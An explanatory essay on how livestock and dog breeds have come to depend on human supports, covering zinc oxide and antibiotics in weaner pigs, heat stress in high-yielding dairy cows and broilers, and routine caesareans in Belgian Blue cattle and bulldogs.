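The European Medicines Agency had concluded that the benefits of zinc oxide did not outweigh the harm from zinc building up in soil. It also saw a risk, which it could not quantify, that zinc favours antibiotic-resistant bacteria. *Effects of removing in-feed antibiotics and zinc oxide* describes four farms that had already tried to stop using both, and had diarrhoea outbreaks.

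Danish prescription records from 2018 to 2023 show that antibiotic use in weaners rose by an average of about 5% in the first five months of the zinc oxide ban and by about 17% after that, according to *The Effect of the Discontinued Use of Zinc Oxide on Antimicrobial Usage*. This looks like the pattern of the 1990s, in which one support replaced another. But use also rose by about 19% on farms that had used no zinc in the year before the ban and so had none to replace.

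If the farms that did not use zinc are a fair guide to what would have happened anyway, the ban may have had little effect. But the estimate depends on whether we compare percentages or doses, because those farms started from a lower level. Suppose that zinc users gave 10 doses per pig before the ban and non-users gave 6. The users' 17% increase is then 1.7 extra doses per pig, and the non-users' 19% increase is 1.1. With these invented figures, the ban would account for none of the users' increase if we compare percentages, but about a third of it if we compare doses.

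Something other than the zinc oxide ban could have raised antibiotic use on all farms. *The VetStat cluster* (Kruse, 2025) points to EU rules that took effect in January 2022 and required vets to follow the dose and duration on a drug's label. Danish vets had often prescribed smaller doses for fewer days. A farmer who used to give 80% of the labelled amount and now gives all of it will buy 25% more antibiotic for the same number of sick piglets. The DTU National Food Institute, which helps run Denmark's antibiotic monitoring programme, also found that the proportion of pigs treated rose in every age group in 2023. The ban can't easily explain the rise in other age groups, since only weaners had been getting zinc oxide.

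Other evidence suggests that the ban did have some effect. In 88 weaner herds that Kruse and colleagues followed, antibiotic use rose and mortality rose slightly, which a change in labelled doses would not explain. Much of the extra antibiotic was neomycin and apramycin, which farmers give for weaning diarrhoea. Swedish sales of aminoglycosides, the class to which both drugs belong, also rose, from 366 kg in 2021 to 661 kg in 2023, and the Public Health Agency of Sweden attributes the increase to the loss of zinc oxide. Resistance to neomycin, one of the replacements for zinc oxide, then became common enough in *E. coli* from pigs that Swedish vets had to start using apramycin.

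British figures fit less neatly. Farmers Weekly's *Zinc oxide ban increases antibiotics use on Danish pig farms* reports that antibiotic use in UK pigs rose from 72 to 85 mg per kilogram of estimated live weight between 2022 and 2023. But British farmers could use zinc until June 2024, so most of the rise came before that deadline. Use was 86 mg in 2024 and fell to 77.2 mg in 2025, the first full year without zinc, according to AHDB's *UK* (2026), a release from the British farm levy board.

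In Denmark the increase has levelled off but not reversed. DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025) reports that antibiotic use in pigs grew by less than 1% in 2024. Dyrenes Beskyttelse's *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026), a statement by Denmark's main animal protection group, cites figures from the same monitoring programme showing that use rose by 2% in 2025 to 74.88 tonnes, including 43.75 tonnes for weaners. Use in sows and older pigs has fallen markedly since 2018, so use in weaners is keeping the total up, as Effektivt Landbrug's *Ny antibiotikaopgørelse* points out from industry data.

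Some of this treatment is probably habit. Ipsen (2026), in *Fødevarestyrelsen fandt regelbrud i 44 procent af kontrollerede grisebesætninger*, reports that Danish inspectors visited 50 pig herds with high antibiotic use and found breaches of the rules in 22. In nearly half the herds, farmers had treated almost all their suckling piglets in 2024. When a farmer treats every piglet, the records can't show how many would have fallen ill without treatment.

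### Whether the weakness is genetic

An employee of a farm hygiene company told Farmers Weekly that zinc had acted "like a sticky plaster, masking deeper issues in piglet health", by which the speaker meant hygiene and housing. The bans show that many weaners depended on drugs, but not why, because a ban affects every pig in the country and leaves no unselected pigs for comparison.

Several findings point to husbandry. In the zinc study, antibiotic use varied about ten times as much between farms with the same vet as it did between vets, and the ban barely affected some farms. If those farms buy breeding stock from the same few companies, as is likely, genes can't explain much of the variation. Danish advisers had studied farms that already weaned without medicinal zinc. Farmers Weekly's *3 tips to help cut zinc oxide from weaner diets* lists low-protein feed, high feed intake and good staff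 among their common features. The advisers looked only at farms that had succeeded, so their work can't show how many others did the same and failed.

Organic herds provide the most striking contrast. Nielsen, Kongsted and colleagues (2021), in *Antibiotic and medical zinc oxide usage*, compared Danish production systems from 2016 to 2018:

| | Indoor | Free-range | Organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily antibiotic doses per 100 weaners | 7.20 | 3.37 | 0.48 |
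| Herds using no medicinal zinc | 19% | 61% | 36% |

Organic weaners received 6.7% as much antibiotic as indoor ones. Overall zinc use did not differ significantly between the systems, so zinc does not explain the gap. Weaning age probably explains much of it. EU organic rules require piglets to be fed milk for at least 40 days, whereas conventional herds normally wean at 21 days, according to Dyrenes Beskyttelse. Organic pigs also have more space and outdoor access. The organic rules limit how often farmers can treat a pig and still sell it as organic, which gives them another reason to use less antibiotic. The difference in health may therefore be smaller than the difference in antibiotic use.

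Nielsen and colleagues compared farming systems without separating out the effect of breed. If organic farmers keep the same crossbred sows as conventional farmers, pigs with those genes can do well on very few antibiotics when piglets are weaned later and have more room. If many organic farmers have chosen hardier or less prolific sows, breeding could account for part of the difference between systems.

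Diet is another explanation that doesn't require genetic decline. In *Reduced levels of zinc for weaners*, Dahl and Maribo argue that the present EU limit on zinc in ordinary feed leaves newly weaned pigs deficient. A 7 kg piglet would have to eat 312 g of this feed a day to get the recommended amount, but studies have found intakes from under 50 g to 235 g. In a Danish trial, piglets whose blood zinc had dropped below its level at weaning had about 1.5 times as many days of diarrhoea in the following week. But sick piglets eat less, so some may have been low in zinc because they were already unwell. Dahl and Maribo represent the farming industry, which wants a higher limit.

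The best candidate for a genetic cause is selection for large litters. Danish sows each raised 21 pigs a year for slaughter in 1992 and 25 in 2007, and they now wean about 34 a year on average. Piglets from large litters tend to be smaller. Göransson considered heavy piglets easier to keep healthy after weaning, and Dahl and Maribo expect a shortage of zinc to harm the smallest most. Selection could therefore have made weaners more dependent on drugs without changing their immune systems. Danish politicians are also concerned about large litters, but because of deaths before weaning, which were 20.3% in 2025. B.T.'s *Dødeligheden blandt pattegrise faldt en anelse sidste år* (2026) reports that the new government has promised to stop "extreme breeding", meaning litters too large for the sow to manage.

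A trial could test whether selection has made weaners more fragile by keeping pigs of old and modern breeding together and withdrawing zinc or antibiotics from half of each type. French researchers have shown how to produce such pigs, using frozen semen from boars of 1977 and 1998. If selection is the cause, the two types should do about equally well with the drugs, but the modern piglets should have more diarrhoea and deaths without them. If both types suffer equally without the drugs, the cause lies in early weaning or something else they share.

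Piglets sired by old and modern boars, but born to the same kind of sow, would differ in their genes but come from litters of about the same size, because that depends mainly on the sow. To test the effect of large litters, researchers would have to breed daughters from both sets of boars and compare the daughters' piglets. Moving some newborns between litters would help separate the effect of crowding at the udder from that of birth weight.

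If such a trial measured deaths, and mortality was around 4%, it would need roughly 3,000 piglets in each of the four groups to detect that withdrawal added two percentage points more deaths in one type than in the other. Diarrhoea is far more common, so a trial that counted days of illness could be much smaller.

Existing records could answer part of the question more cheaply. The tags in the Danish Crown programme recorded which pigs had needed antibiotics. Linking those records to the pigs' fathers could show whether some families needed treatment more than others in the same barn. Farm records from before and after June 2022 could show whether the loss of zinc hurt some boars' offspring more than others. These comparisons could reveal genetic differences in dependence today, but only the old semen could show whether dependence has grown.

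## Heat as a test of high-producing cows and broilers

Hot weather comes and goes, unlike a drug ban, which changes conditions once for every farm in a country. Farmers therefore record the same cow's milk in both mild and hot weeks, and researchers can see which families lose the most milk when the temperature rises. Heat also tests high output directly, because an animal that produces more has more body heat to get rid of.

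### Where the heat comes from

A cow releases heat at every step between feed and milk. Microbes in her rumen, the large first chamber of the stomach, give off heat as they ferment fibre. J-Milk's *暑熱ストレスに強い乳牛づくり、オーストラリアの遺伝的アプローチ* (2025), a Japanese dairy industry report, gives this heat as one reason cows eat less in hot weather. Her tissues also lose some energy as heat when they turn nutrients into milk. If she can't shed heat as fast as she makes it, her temperature rises and she eats less, which reduces both the heat and the milk she produces.

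Purwanto and colleagues measured heat production in Holsteins in 1990. Cows giving 18.5 kg of milk a day produced 27.3% more heat than cows that were not milking, and cows giving 31.6 kg produced 48.5% more. The higher-yielding group gave 71% more milk than the lower-yielding group but made only about 17% more heat in total, because every cow makes a good deal of heat just by staying alive. But a cow's skin and lungs don't grow in proportion to her yield, so the extra heat brings her closer to the most she can lose.

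### The temperature-humidity index

Cattle lose much of their heat in hot weather by evaporating water from the skin and lungs, which works poorly in damp air. Researchers therefore combine temperature and humidity in one number, the temperature-humidity index (THI):

THI = (1.8T + 32) − (0.55 − 0.0055RH) × (1.8T − 26.8)

T is the air temperature in °C and RH is the relative humidity in per cent. At 30 °C and 60% humidity, the first bracket is 86, the second is 0.22 and the third is 27.2, so the index is 86 − (0.22 × 27.2), or about 80. At the same temperature and 20% humidity, it is about 74. Some studies use 26 instead of 26.8, which changes the result by less than half a unit.

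No single weighting of humidity suits every climate. *Studies on Genetics of Heat Stress in US Holsteins* (Bohmanova, 2006) compared seven versions of the temperature-humidity index. Versions that gave more weight to humidity detected milk losses best in humid regions, while those that gave more weight to temperature worked best in semi-arid ones. The index is usually calculated from public weather station data, so it describes the air outside the barn and gives the same value for a cow under a fan as for one in a still barn next door.

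### A threshold and a slope

Ravagnolo and Misztal (2000), in *Genetic component of heat stress in dairy cattle, parameter estimation*, matched 119,205 milk records from 15,002 Holsteins in Georgia with readings from 21 weather stations. They assumed that heat has no effect up to a threshold, which they set at 72, and that yield then falls in a straight line:

yield = level − slope × (THI − 72), when THI is above 72

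This model is a reaction norm whose slope changes at one point. To estimate a bull's heat tolerance, it compares each daughter with herd-mates whose milk was weighed on the same day, after allowing for age and stage of lactation. If a bull's daughters match their herd-mates in spring but produce less than them whenever the index rises, he passes on a steep slope. Comparing cows within herds removes differences in cooling between farms. It also removes the average effect of heat, so the method shows which families are more sensitive than others, but not how much heat affects the breed as a whole.

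At a temperature-humidity index of 86, roughly 36 °C at 50% humidity, genetic differences in heat tolerance were as important as those in general yield. The genetic correlation between yield and heat tolerance was −0.36, and Ravagnolo and Misztal concluded that selection for production was reducing heat tolerance.

Using a single threshold for all cows is unrealistic, but it seems to matter little for selection. Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues (2010), in *Studies on heat stress in dairy cattle and pigs*, describe a model that gave each cow her own threshold. Cows with higher thresholds also had gentler slopes (correlation −0.9), so ranking on slope alone picks out nearly the same animals as ranking on both.

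Later estimates agree with the one from Georgia. *Heat Stress Effects on Milk Production and the Genomic Architecture of Thermotolerance*, a 2026 review, gives a typical range of −0.20 to −0.45. *From satellites to the milking parlor* (Neves, Bignardi and colleagues, 2026) reports about −0.4 in 253,972 Brazilian Holsteins and −0.28 in Gir, a humped breed that farmers in the tropics keep partly for its heat tolerance. *Breeding for thermotolerance in dairy cattle* (Carabaño, Díaz and Ramón, 2025) reports −0.38 for fat and −0.59 for milk in Spanish Holsteins.

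### Kilograms lost and percentages lost

Part of this negative correlation could be a matter of scale. Here are the daughters of three invented bulls:

| Daughters of | Mild day | Loss per unit above 72 | Yield at THI 80 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull A | 32 kg | 0.300 kg | 29.6 kg | 2.4 kg (7.5%) |
| Bull B | 24 kg | 0.225 kg | 22.2 kg | 1.8 kg (7.5%) |
| Bull C | 30 kg | 0.150 kg | 28.8 kg | 1.2 kg (4%) |

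B counts as more heat-tolerant than A when the loss is measured in kilograms, although both groups lose the same share of their milk to heat. C is more tolerant than A by either measure. If every bull were like A or B, the data in kilograms would show a perfect antagonism between yield and heat tolerance, even though high-yielding cows would not lose a larger share of their milk.

The Brazilian estimates of milk loss depend heavily on the source of the weather data. With weather-station data, Holsteins lost at most 1.56 kg a day on average and Gir cows 0.37 kg, or about 5% and 2% of their mean yields. When Neves and colleagues used satellite-based data for all herds, the losses were 0.52 kg and 0.44 kg. Holsteins still lost more milk, but a smaller share of their yield (1.9%, against 2.9% for Gir). The two breeds also live in different regions under different management, so we can't tell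 from these averages which is more sensitive to heat. Bulls within a breed ranked nearly the same with either data source, with a correlation of 0.97 in Holsteins.

*Impact of Heat Stress on Milk Yield, Milk Fat-to-Protein Ratio* compares 21,278 Thai-Holstein cows in Thailand with different shares of Holstein genes. Milk yield and conception rate fell once the temperature-humidity index reached 76, and the effects were more severe in cows with a higher share of Holstein genes.

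### What has changed over the generations

Aguilar, Misztal and Tsuruta (2010), in *Genetic trends of milk yield under heat stress for US Holsteins*, had enough data to follow the slope over time: 90 million milk records from 5.4 million cows in their first three lactations. They estimated the yearly genetic change in daily yield, first in mild weather and then in the loss at 5 °C above the threshold:

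| Lactation | Gain in mild weather | Change in yield due to heat |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.140 kg a year | −0.002 kg a year |
| Second | +0.172 kg a year | −0.035 kg a year |
| Third | +0.168 kg a year | −0.038 kg a year |

Young cows hardly changed, but in older cows heat cancelled about a fifth of each year's genetic gain, which is more than their higher yield alone would explain. Neves and colleagues cite an average US loss of 0.168 kg per index unit. A rise of 5 °C is 9 units, so an average Holstein would lose about 1.5 kg, or 5% of a 30 kg yield. If sensitivity had risen only in proportion to yield, heat would have cancelled about 5% of the gain, not 20%. The calculation is rough and combines two studies, but it suggests that older Holsteins also became more sensitive in percentage terms.

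Modern cows still give more milk in hot weather than their ancestors did. Over 20 years, the second-lactation gains add up to 3.4 kg in mild weather and 2.7 kg in heat. Vinet, Mattalia and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from about four million French cows in *Effect of temperature-humidity index on the evolution of trade-offs*. They find that the animals with the best breeding values for production will lose the most as temperatures rise, but should remain among the most productive during heat waves. For milk alone, then, cooling makes the genetic gain look larger than it would be in the heat, but it doesn't hide a decline.

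In the Brazilian data, heat tolerance declined as yield rose, most clearly in Holsteins born before about 2008. It also declined in Gir cattle from the early 1990s, so originating in a hot country does not protect a breed's heat tolerance once breeders select hard for milk. Neves and colleagues note that earlier research in Australia found a slight decline in both Holsteins and Jerseys.

The threshold may also have fallen. Misztal, Brito and Lourenco (2024), in *Breeding for improved heat tolerance in dairy cattle*, report that estimates for US Holsteins fell from 72 to 69 in about twenty years. They suspect the true change is larger, because better cooling over the same period would have masked much of the heat stress. But the earlier estimate came from Georgia alone, so some of the difference may be due to differences between farms rather than changes in the cows.

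### Fertility, survival and older cows

If cows still milk well in the heat, any hidden harm is more likely to be to their health and fertility. In a sketch by Misztal, Brito and Lourenco, a modern cow has two heat thresholds. Above the lower one, her milk yield drops only slightly, but her temperature rises and her fertility suffers. Above the upper one, her milk yield falls steeply and she is more likely to become ill or die. A farmer who tracks only milk yield would miss most of the effects that occur between the two thresholds.

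When Aguilar and colleagues compared the 100 most heat-tolerant bulls with the 100 least tolerant, the tolerant bulls' daughters gave less milk but were more fertile and stayed longer in the herd. In a separate US evaluation based on seasonal changes in the time cows took to conceive, the most tolerant bulls' daughters had productive lives two months longer and a pregnancy rate more than three percentage points higher, but the bulls' official evaluations for milk were 436 kg lower.

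European studies disagree on whether high-yielding cows lose more fertility than others when it gets hot. In the Spanish data, genetic merit for yield had almost no correlation with the drop in conception rate (between −0.06 and 0.07). The conflict between milk yield and fertility even disappeared as heat increased, with the genetic correlation going from −0.30 in mild weather to about zero in extreme heat. Vinet and colleagues also don't expect the general trade-off to worsen, but they found that the best producers would lose the most fertility as well as the most milk.

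Both studies used cows in their first lactation, when Aguilar and colleagues found almost no genetic deterioration. Heat matters more later in life. Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues report that the genetic variance in protein yield lost to heat was five times as large in the third lactation as in the first. Only 25% of the first-lactation cows in their data had third-lactation records, and the researchers suggest that heat may be one reason so many were culled. If so, farmers cull the cows that suffer most from heat before anyone can measure them at their most sensitive age, and the survivors make the breed look more heat-tolerant than it is. Timed insemination and cooling also obscure the effects of heat in fertility records.

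### Broilers in the heat

For some growing animals, selection in mild conditions is a poor way to improve growth in heat. Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues describe pig data in which the genetic correlation between carcass weight under the lowest and highest heat loads was only 0.4. Heritability was 0.14 under the lowest load and 0.28 under the highest. By Falconer's ratio, selecting these pigs in mild weather would give just 28% of the improvement in hot-weather growth that selecting them in the heat would.

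Broilers have even more trouble losing heat than pigs or cows. A fast-growing chick eats a lot for its size, has no sweat glands and is covered in insulating feathers, so in hot air it cools itself mainly by panting. Deeb and Cahaner compared chicks from parents selected for weight with chicks from unselected parents at normal and high temperatures. Heat slowed growth more in the chicks of selected parents. As with milk, a larger drop in growth doesn't by itself mean that fast-growing birds end up lighter than slow-growing ones.

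The naked-neck gene, a natural mutation, reduces a chicken's plumage by about a fifth in birds with one copy and about two-fifths in birds with two. Cahaner, Deeb and Gutman (1993) found that fast-growing broilers with the gene outgrew their fully feathered counterparts in hot conditions. Since the gene's main effect is to remove insulation, the result indicates that trouble shedding heat was limiting the feathered birds' growth. It doesn't show that selection had damaged their ability to shed heat, because selection may only have given them more heat to shed through the same feathers.

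### Fans, sprinklers and closed houses

Fans carry heat away from an animal, and sprinklers wet a cow's coat so that evaporation cools her skin. An Iowa farmer with 290 cows told the news site Sentient that extra fans cut milk losses on the hottest days from 10–12 pounds per cow to 2–6 pounds.

The best larger-scale evidence comes from Israel, where dairy farms are well equipped. In *High-frequency data reveal limits of adaptation to heat in animal agriculture*, Palandri, Frank and colleagues (2025) combined 320 million daily milk records from 12 years with a survey of farms. Extreme heat cut yield by up to 10%, and the effect lasted more than ten days. According to Climate Attribution's summary, cows at more productive stages suffered more.

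University of Chicago (2026) reports that cooling removed half the impact of heat on days with a wet-bulb temperature of 18–20 °C, but less than 40% on days above 24 °C. Wet-bulb temperature is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which shows how far evaporation can cool a surface. As it rises, sprinklers and sweating both work less well. Cooling therefore helps least on the days when cows need it most, and a herd that looks comfortable through ordinary summers may still do badly in a severe heat wave.

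Cows also need cooling when they are not giving milk. *Whole Genome Mapping Reveals Novel Genes and Pathways Involved in Milk Production* cites Florida research in which cows without cooling in the dry period before calving gave about 1,200 kg less milk in the next lactation. Equipment, electricity and water cost money, but the extra milk quickly repaid the investment for a typical Israeli farm, though it may not elsewhere. Misztal, Brito and Lourenco say dairying has already become unprofitable in Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, and they expect that cooling will have to keep improving as the climate warms.

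Cooling does not seem to change which bulls rank best for heat tolerance. When US researchers evaluated heat tolerance separately in the southeast, where farmers cool intensively, and the northwest, where they cool less or not at all, well-proven bulls' breeding values in the two regions had a correlation of 0.8. Cooling may shrink the differences between families while leaving their order much the same. Breeders can therefore still learn about heat tolerance from cooled herds, though less precisely.

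A closed poultry house depends heavily on its fans because thousands of birds heat the air inside and can make it hotter than the air outside. When the outdoor temperature is over 30 °C in the shade, EU rules for densely stocked broiler houses allow the indoor temperature to be up to 3 °C higher. If the power fails on such a day, birds can begin to die long before anyone gets the fans running again. EU law therefore requires a backup system and an alarm wherever animals' health depends on artificial ventilation.

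Such a disaster is poor evidence about genes. A crowded house of slow-growing chickens would also overheat, though later, because each bird makes less heat. To separate the effects of breeding from those of stocking density, researchers would need to keep both types of bird in the same house at the same weight per square metre, and even then the fast-growing birds would be younger.

### Breeding cattle that cope with heat

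Farmers have to pay for cooling every summer, but genetic gains are permanent and accumulate, as Nguyen, Bowman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Genomic selection for tolerance to heat stress in Australian dairy cattle*. Their work led to the first national breeding value for heat tolerance, which Australia introduced in 2017. Australian cows live mostly outdoors, so weather records describe their surroundings better than those of cows kept under fans.

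*Selection for heat tolerance* (Shaffer and Nguyen, 2025) describes how researchers estimate the rate at which each cow's milk, fat and protein decline above an index of 60, then combine the daughters' rates into a value for each sire. They also relate these rates to tens of thousands of DNA markers, which lets them predict the heat tolerance of a young bull that has no daughters yet. With records up to 2021, the reliability of the prediction rose from 0.38 to 0.48 for Holsteins but did not improve for Jerseys. Reliability is the square of the correlation between predicted and true breeding values, so 0.48 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

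The heat tolerance scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 (Pryce, 2019). The Yarrawonga Chronicle, a local newspaper, reports that in August 2024 only a third of the Holsteins on Australia's list of recommended bulls scored 100 or more. The other two-thirds were below average for heat tolerance, as one would expect when the list mainly rewards other traits. Even so, 197 bulls scored 100 or more, up from only a handful in December 2016.

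Shaffer and Nguyen say the breeding value has been independently validated in Australia and the United States. In the Australian test, Garner and colleagues (2016) put cows with high and low predicted tolerance through a simulated heat wave in climate chambers, and the tolerant cows stayed cooler and lost less milk. In the American test, however, tolerant cows' rectal temperatures were only 0.1 °C lower and they produced 5% less milk, according to Misztal, Brito and Lourenco.

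Cooling may explain why the American difference was so small. Dikmen, Vukasinovic and colleagues (2025), in *Relationships between novel breeding values for heat tolerance and rectal temperature*, tested two newer breeding values from the animal health company Zoetis, which employs two of the researchers. They took the temperatures of about 3,600 cows on five hot but well-cooled farms in Florida, California and Türkiye. The average index in the barns was 82, yet about half the readings were no higher than normal. Average temperatures again differed by less than 0.1 °C between genetic groups, but the share of overheated cows differed more:

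| Readings above 39 °C | Least tolerant quarter | Most tolerant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked on conception rate in heat | 29.4% | 20.5% |
| Ranked on milk yield in heat | 28.0% | 21.1% |

The breeding values did not include any of these cows' own milk or fertility records, so those records were a fair test of the predictions. The fans and sprinklers probably hid much of the difference these cows would have shown in an uncooled barn.

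Selecting for low milk loss in the heat can also favour cows that give less milk to begin with. Lemal, Wijnrocx and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the genetic potential of a milk mid-infrared prediction of heat stress*, object that the usual measures cover only production, and propose detecting heat stress from the infrared spectrum of the milk. They found this measure to be heritable, with favourable genetic correlations with the traits breeders already record. Misztal, Brito and Lourenco add that the best cow for a short, hot summer might be one that cuts her yield sharply, protects her fertility and recovers within days. A breeding value based on milk loss would class such a cow as intolerant of heat.

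Breeders can also use a single gene with a large effect. The slick variant gives cattle a short, sleek coat that helps them lose heat. Dairy Global's *Selection strategies for thermotolerance in dairy cattle* (2024) traces it to a deletion in the gene for the receptor of the hormone prolactin. Breeders brought the variant into Holsteins by crossing them with Senepol cattle from the Caribbean, then breeding back to Holsteins for several generations. In Florida, these slick cows stayed cooler than ordinary Holsteins, and their milk yield dropped less in summer.

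Gene editing can make a similar change without years of backcrossing, and in 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of meat from two gene-edited, slick-coated beef cattle and their offspring. Like the naked neck in chickens, a slick coat helps the animal lose heat but does not reduce the heat that high output generates. If breeders then select for still more milk, the added heat could use up the extra cooling capacity.

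## Breeds that depend on caesarean birth

A farmer can turn off the fans for an hour to see how the cows cope, but withholding a caesarean can kill both cow and calf if the calf is too big for its mother's pelvis. Researchers therefore judge a breed's dependence on caesareans by measuring pelvises, studying the few herds that manage without routine surgery, and counting how often vets operate.

### Double muscling in the Belgian Blue

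The Belgian Blue is a beef breed with very large muscles on its shoulders and hindquarters. In most cattle, the protein myostatin limits muscle growth. Belgian Blues are missing 11 letters of DNA from the myostatin gene, so they cannot make a working version of the protein. Calves that inherit the deletion from both parents grow extra muscle fibres before birth, a condition breeders call double muscling.

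Birth then becomes difficult, mainly because the calf is heavy and its mother's pelvis is relatively small, according to Van Zeveren, Groen and colleagues, who describe caesarean section as the only possible way of calving in the breed. The narrow pelvises are an unintended side effect of selection for heavy muscling, according to Ten Napel and Bonekamp (2024) in *Tweede evaluatie voortgang Plan van Aanpak*, an evaluation for the Dutch government.

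Without surgery, that side effect would have limited selection for muscle, because the most muscular families would have lost the most cows and calves during calving. Routine caesareans removed this limit, much as artificial insemination did for turkeys too heavy to mate. Breeders could keep choosing the most muscular animals until nearly the whole breed carried two copies of the deletion.

In Belgium, vets now deliver more than 90% of purebred Belgian Blue calves by planned caesarean. Ten Napel and Bonekamp put the Dutch share at 85 to 90% in 2014, both for Belgian Blues and for the Improved Red and White, another double-muscled breed. In Denmark, the breed association cut the rate from more than 50% to just under 10% after a public debate in the late 1990s, according to Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) in *Welfare of beef cattle*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority.

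### What the operation costs

A caesarean can lead to infection of the uterus or the lining of the abdomen, so vets commonly give preventive antibiotics, which are a further form of support. Scar tissue may later bind the ovary or its tube, which reduces fertility, or stop the uterus from stretching, which raises the risk of losing the next calf. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues add that Belgian Blue cows produced less colostrum, and of poorer quality, after longer operations. Colostrum is the first milk, which protects a calf against disease.

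Some researchers know of no study on repeated caesareans in cattle, so they infer from research on women that having several makes bleeding, infection and internal scarring more likely. This gap is surprising because Belgian Blue cows commonly have a caesarean for every calf.

A caesarean is profitable if the operation costs less than the extra value of the carcass. Suppose, using invented prices, that the operation costs €150 and a 450 kg double-muscled carcass sells for €1 more per kilogram than an ordinary one. The farmer spends €150 to gain €450. A less muscular calf that needs no operation would be the better choice only if the price difference were less than 33 cents per kilogram. Farmers may therefore be reluctant to give up muscle for easier births.

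### How surgery relaxes selection

The effect on selection is easiest to see in a simplified herd. Suppose one cow in five has a pelvis too narrow to give birth, and dies without surgery before leaving any offspring. If pelvic size follows a bell curve, the surviving mothers average 0.35 standard deviations above the herd as a whole. With a heritability of about one third, and no selection among the bulls, the next generation's average rises by:

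0.35 × 0.33 / 2 = 0.06 standard deviations

Dividing by two accounts for selection having acted only on the mothers. The gain is small, but it recurs every generation and works against any selection that narrows the pelvis. If surgery saves every cow, the gain disappears. Surgery also saves calves that carry genes for large size and, often, for a narrow pelvis like their mother's.

Without this selection, average pelvic width would stay roughly the same unless something else reduced it, as selection for muscle did in the Belgian Blue.

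Routine surgery also deprives breeders of the information they need to reverse the trend. When every cow has a planned caesarean, breeders can't tell from her record whether she could have calved unaided, or which bulls produce daughters with wider pelvises. They therefore have to measure the pelvis directly.

### Selecting for natural calving

A technician can measure a living cow's pelvis with a pelvimeter, a calliper-like instrument inserted through the rectum. Kolkman (2007), in *De herhaalbaarheid van bekkenmetingen van Belgisch Witblauwe runderen*, tested whether one technician got the same result twice and whether two technicians agreed. The calf's size matters too. Kolkman, Opsomer and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of body measurements of newborn purebred Belgian Blue calves*, measured nine parts of newborn calves, including the width of the shoulders and hips, to find out which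 ones prevent a natural birth and how much they vary. Variation matters because breeders can make no progress on a measurement that hardly differs between animals.

Pelvic size varies considerably. Ten Napel and Bonekamp give heritabilities of 30 to 37% for the pelvis's internal height and width. Earlier Dutch research had found that a cow's chance of calving naturally depended more on internal pelvic height than on whether she carried the double-muscling factor, and that this chance rose quickly from a height of 20.5 cm.

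In 2014 the Dutch herd books, which register purebred cattle, set out to use this. They aimed for natural births in 60% of Belgian Blues by 2030 and 50% of Improved Reds by 2035. Technicians took 9,820 measurements over the next ten years, yet Ten Napel and Bonekamp now expect at most 32% in either breed by 2035:

| | Belgian Blue | Improved Red and White |
|---|---|---|
| Target herds that ever took part | 141 of 565 | 117 of 207 |
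| Change in average pelvic height | Almost none | About +0.5 cm |
| Inseminations from bulls favourable for pelvic height | Just under 50% | Over 75% |
| Forecast for 2035, made in 2018 | About 40% | About 40% |
| Forecast for 2035, made in 2024 | At most 32% | At most 32% |

The Belgian Blue hardly changed because its breeders as a group hardly selected for a wider pelvis. The average bull they used had a breeding value close to zero for pelvic height. Some of these bulls came from Belgium, which has no breeding programme for natural births.

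Caesareans slow the effort to breed cows that can calve naturally. A double-muscled cow usually has no more than three or four calves, partly because farmers limit the number of operations and partly because she is worth so much as meat. Farmers therefore keep nearly all their heifer calves as replacements and select mainly through their choice of bull. But a young bull gets a breeding value for pelvic height only once his daughters are old enough to measure, so breeders use him for about three years without that information. At the pace Ten Napel and Bonekamp observed, less than two generations remain before 2035.

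In a few herds where breeders actively select for a wider pelvis, 50 to 70% of births are already natural, with calves of normal weight. These breeders often choose bulls from one another's farms instead of buying semen. Their herds show that the breed can calve naturally much more often than it usually does, although such committed breeders may also be unusually good at supervising births.

The Danish association chose bulls whose calves caused fewer difficult births and also fed pregnant cows so that they would be leaner at calving, so the drop in its caesarean rate can't all be due to genes. Selection alone works in other beef cattle. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues describe a comparison across seven populations in which heifers selected for easy calving had calves 2.6 kg lighter at birth and needed help 7 percentage points less often at their first calving. The calves had caught up in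 weight by weaning.

Selecting only for small calves may produce cows that have difficulty giving birth, because some studies find a negative genetic correlation between being born easily and giving birth easily. One plausible reason is that small calves grow into cows with small pelvises. Italian breeders of the Piedmontese, a breed with a different myostatin mutation, select for both traits. They use one index for breeding meat calves and another for breeding replacement cows, and the two traits together make up 48% of the weight in each. The index for meat calves puts more of that weight on being born easily, and the index for cows puts more on giving birth easily.

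### Restricting the breed

European authorities and Dutch breeders disagree about what has to change. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues recommend that farmers stop breeding from cattle with two copies of the double-muscling gene, which would end the Belgian Blue in its present form. Breeders in the Dutch programme assume they can keep the muscle and put it on a larger skeleton. The herds with 50 to 70% natural births partly support the Dutch view, but the programme's own calculations use an assumed caesarean rate of 10% for cows with a wide pelvis.

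Countries have found it hard to keep the Belgian Blue out. Sweden restricted insemination with the breed's semen on welfare grounds, but in 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled that a member state could not block semen from bulls that another member state had accepted for breeding. Denmark and the Netherlands have relied on their breeders, under pressure from the public or government, to change the cattle.

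### Flat-faced dogs

Some dog breeds also depend on caesarean birth. Bulldog puppies have broad, rounded heads that are large for their mother's pelvis. *Analysis of Heart Rate Variability in Newborns Dogs* describes flat-faced breeds as having a narrower pelvis and a shorter pelvic canal than other dogs. Breeders selected these dogs for the shape of the head and body rather than for meat.

Evans and Adams (2010) produced the best-known figures on caesarean rates in dog breeds, using a 2004 survey in which members of British breed clubs reported how their bitches had given birth over the previous ten years. The data covered 22,005 litters from 13,141 bitches in 151 breeds. Vets had delivered 92.3% of Boston terrier litters by caesarean, 86.1% of bulldog litters and 81.3% of French bulldog litters.

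The survey did not separate emergency caesareans from planned ones. *C-Section Cross Section*, a Clinician's Brief veterinary commentary on the figures, notes that owners of these three breeds often choose surgery before labour starts, so nobody finds out which bitches could have given birth without it.

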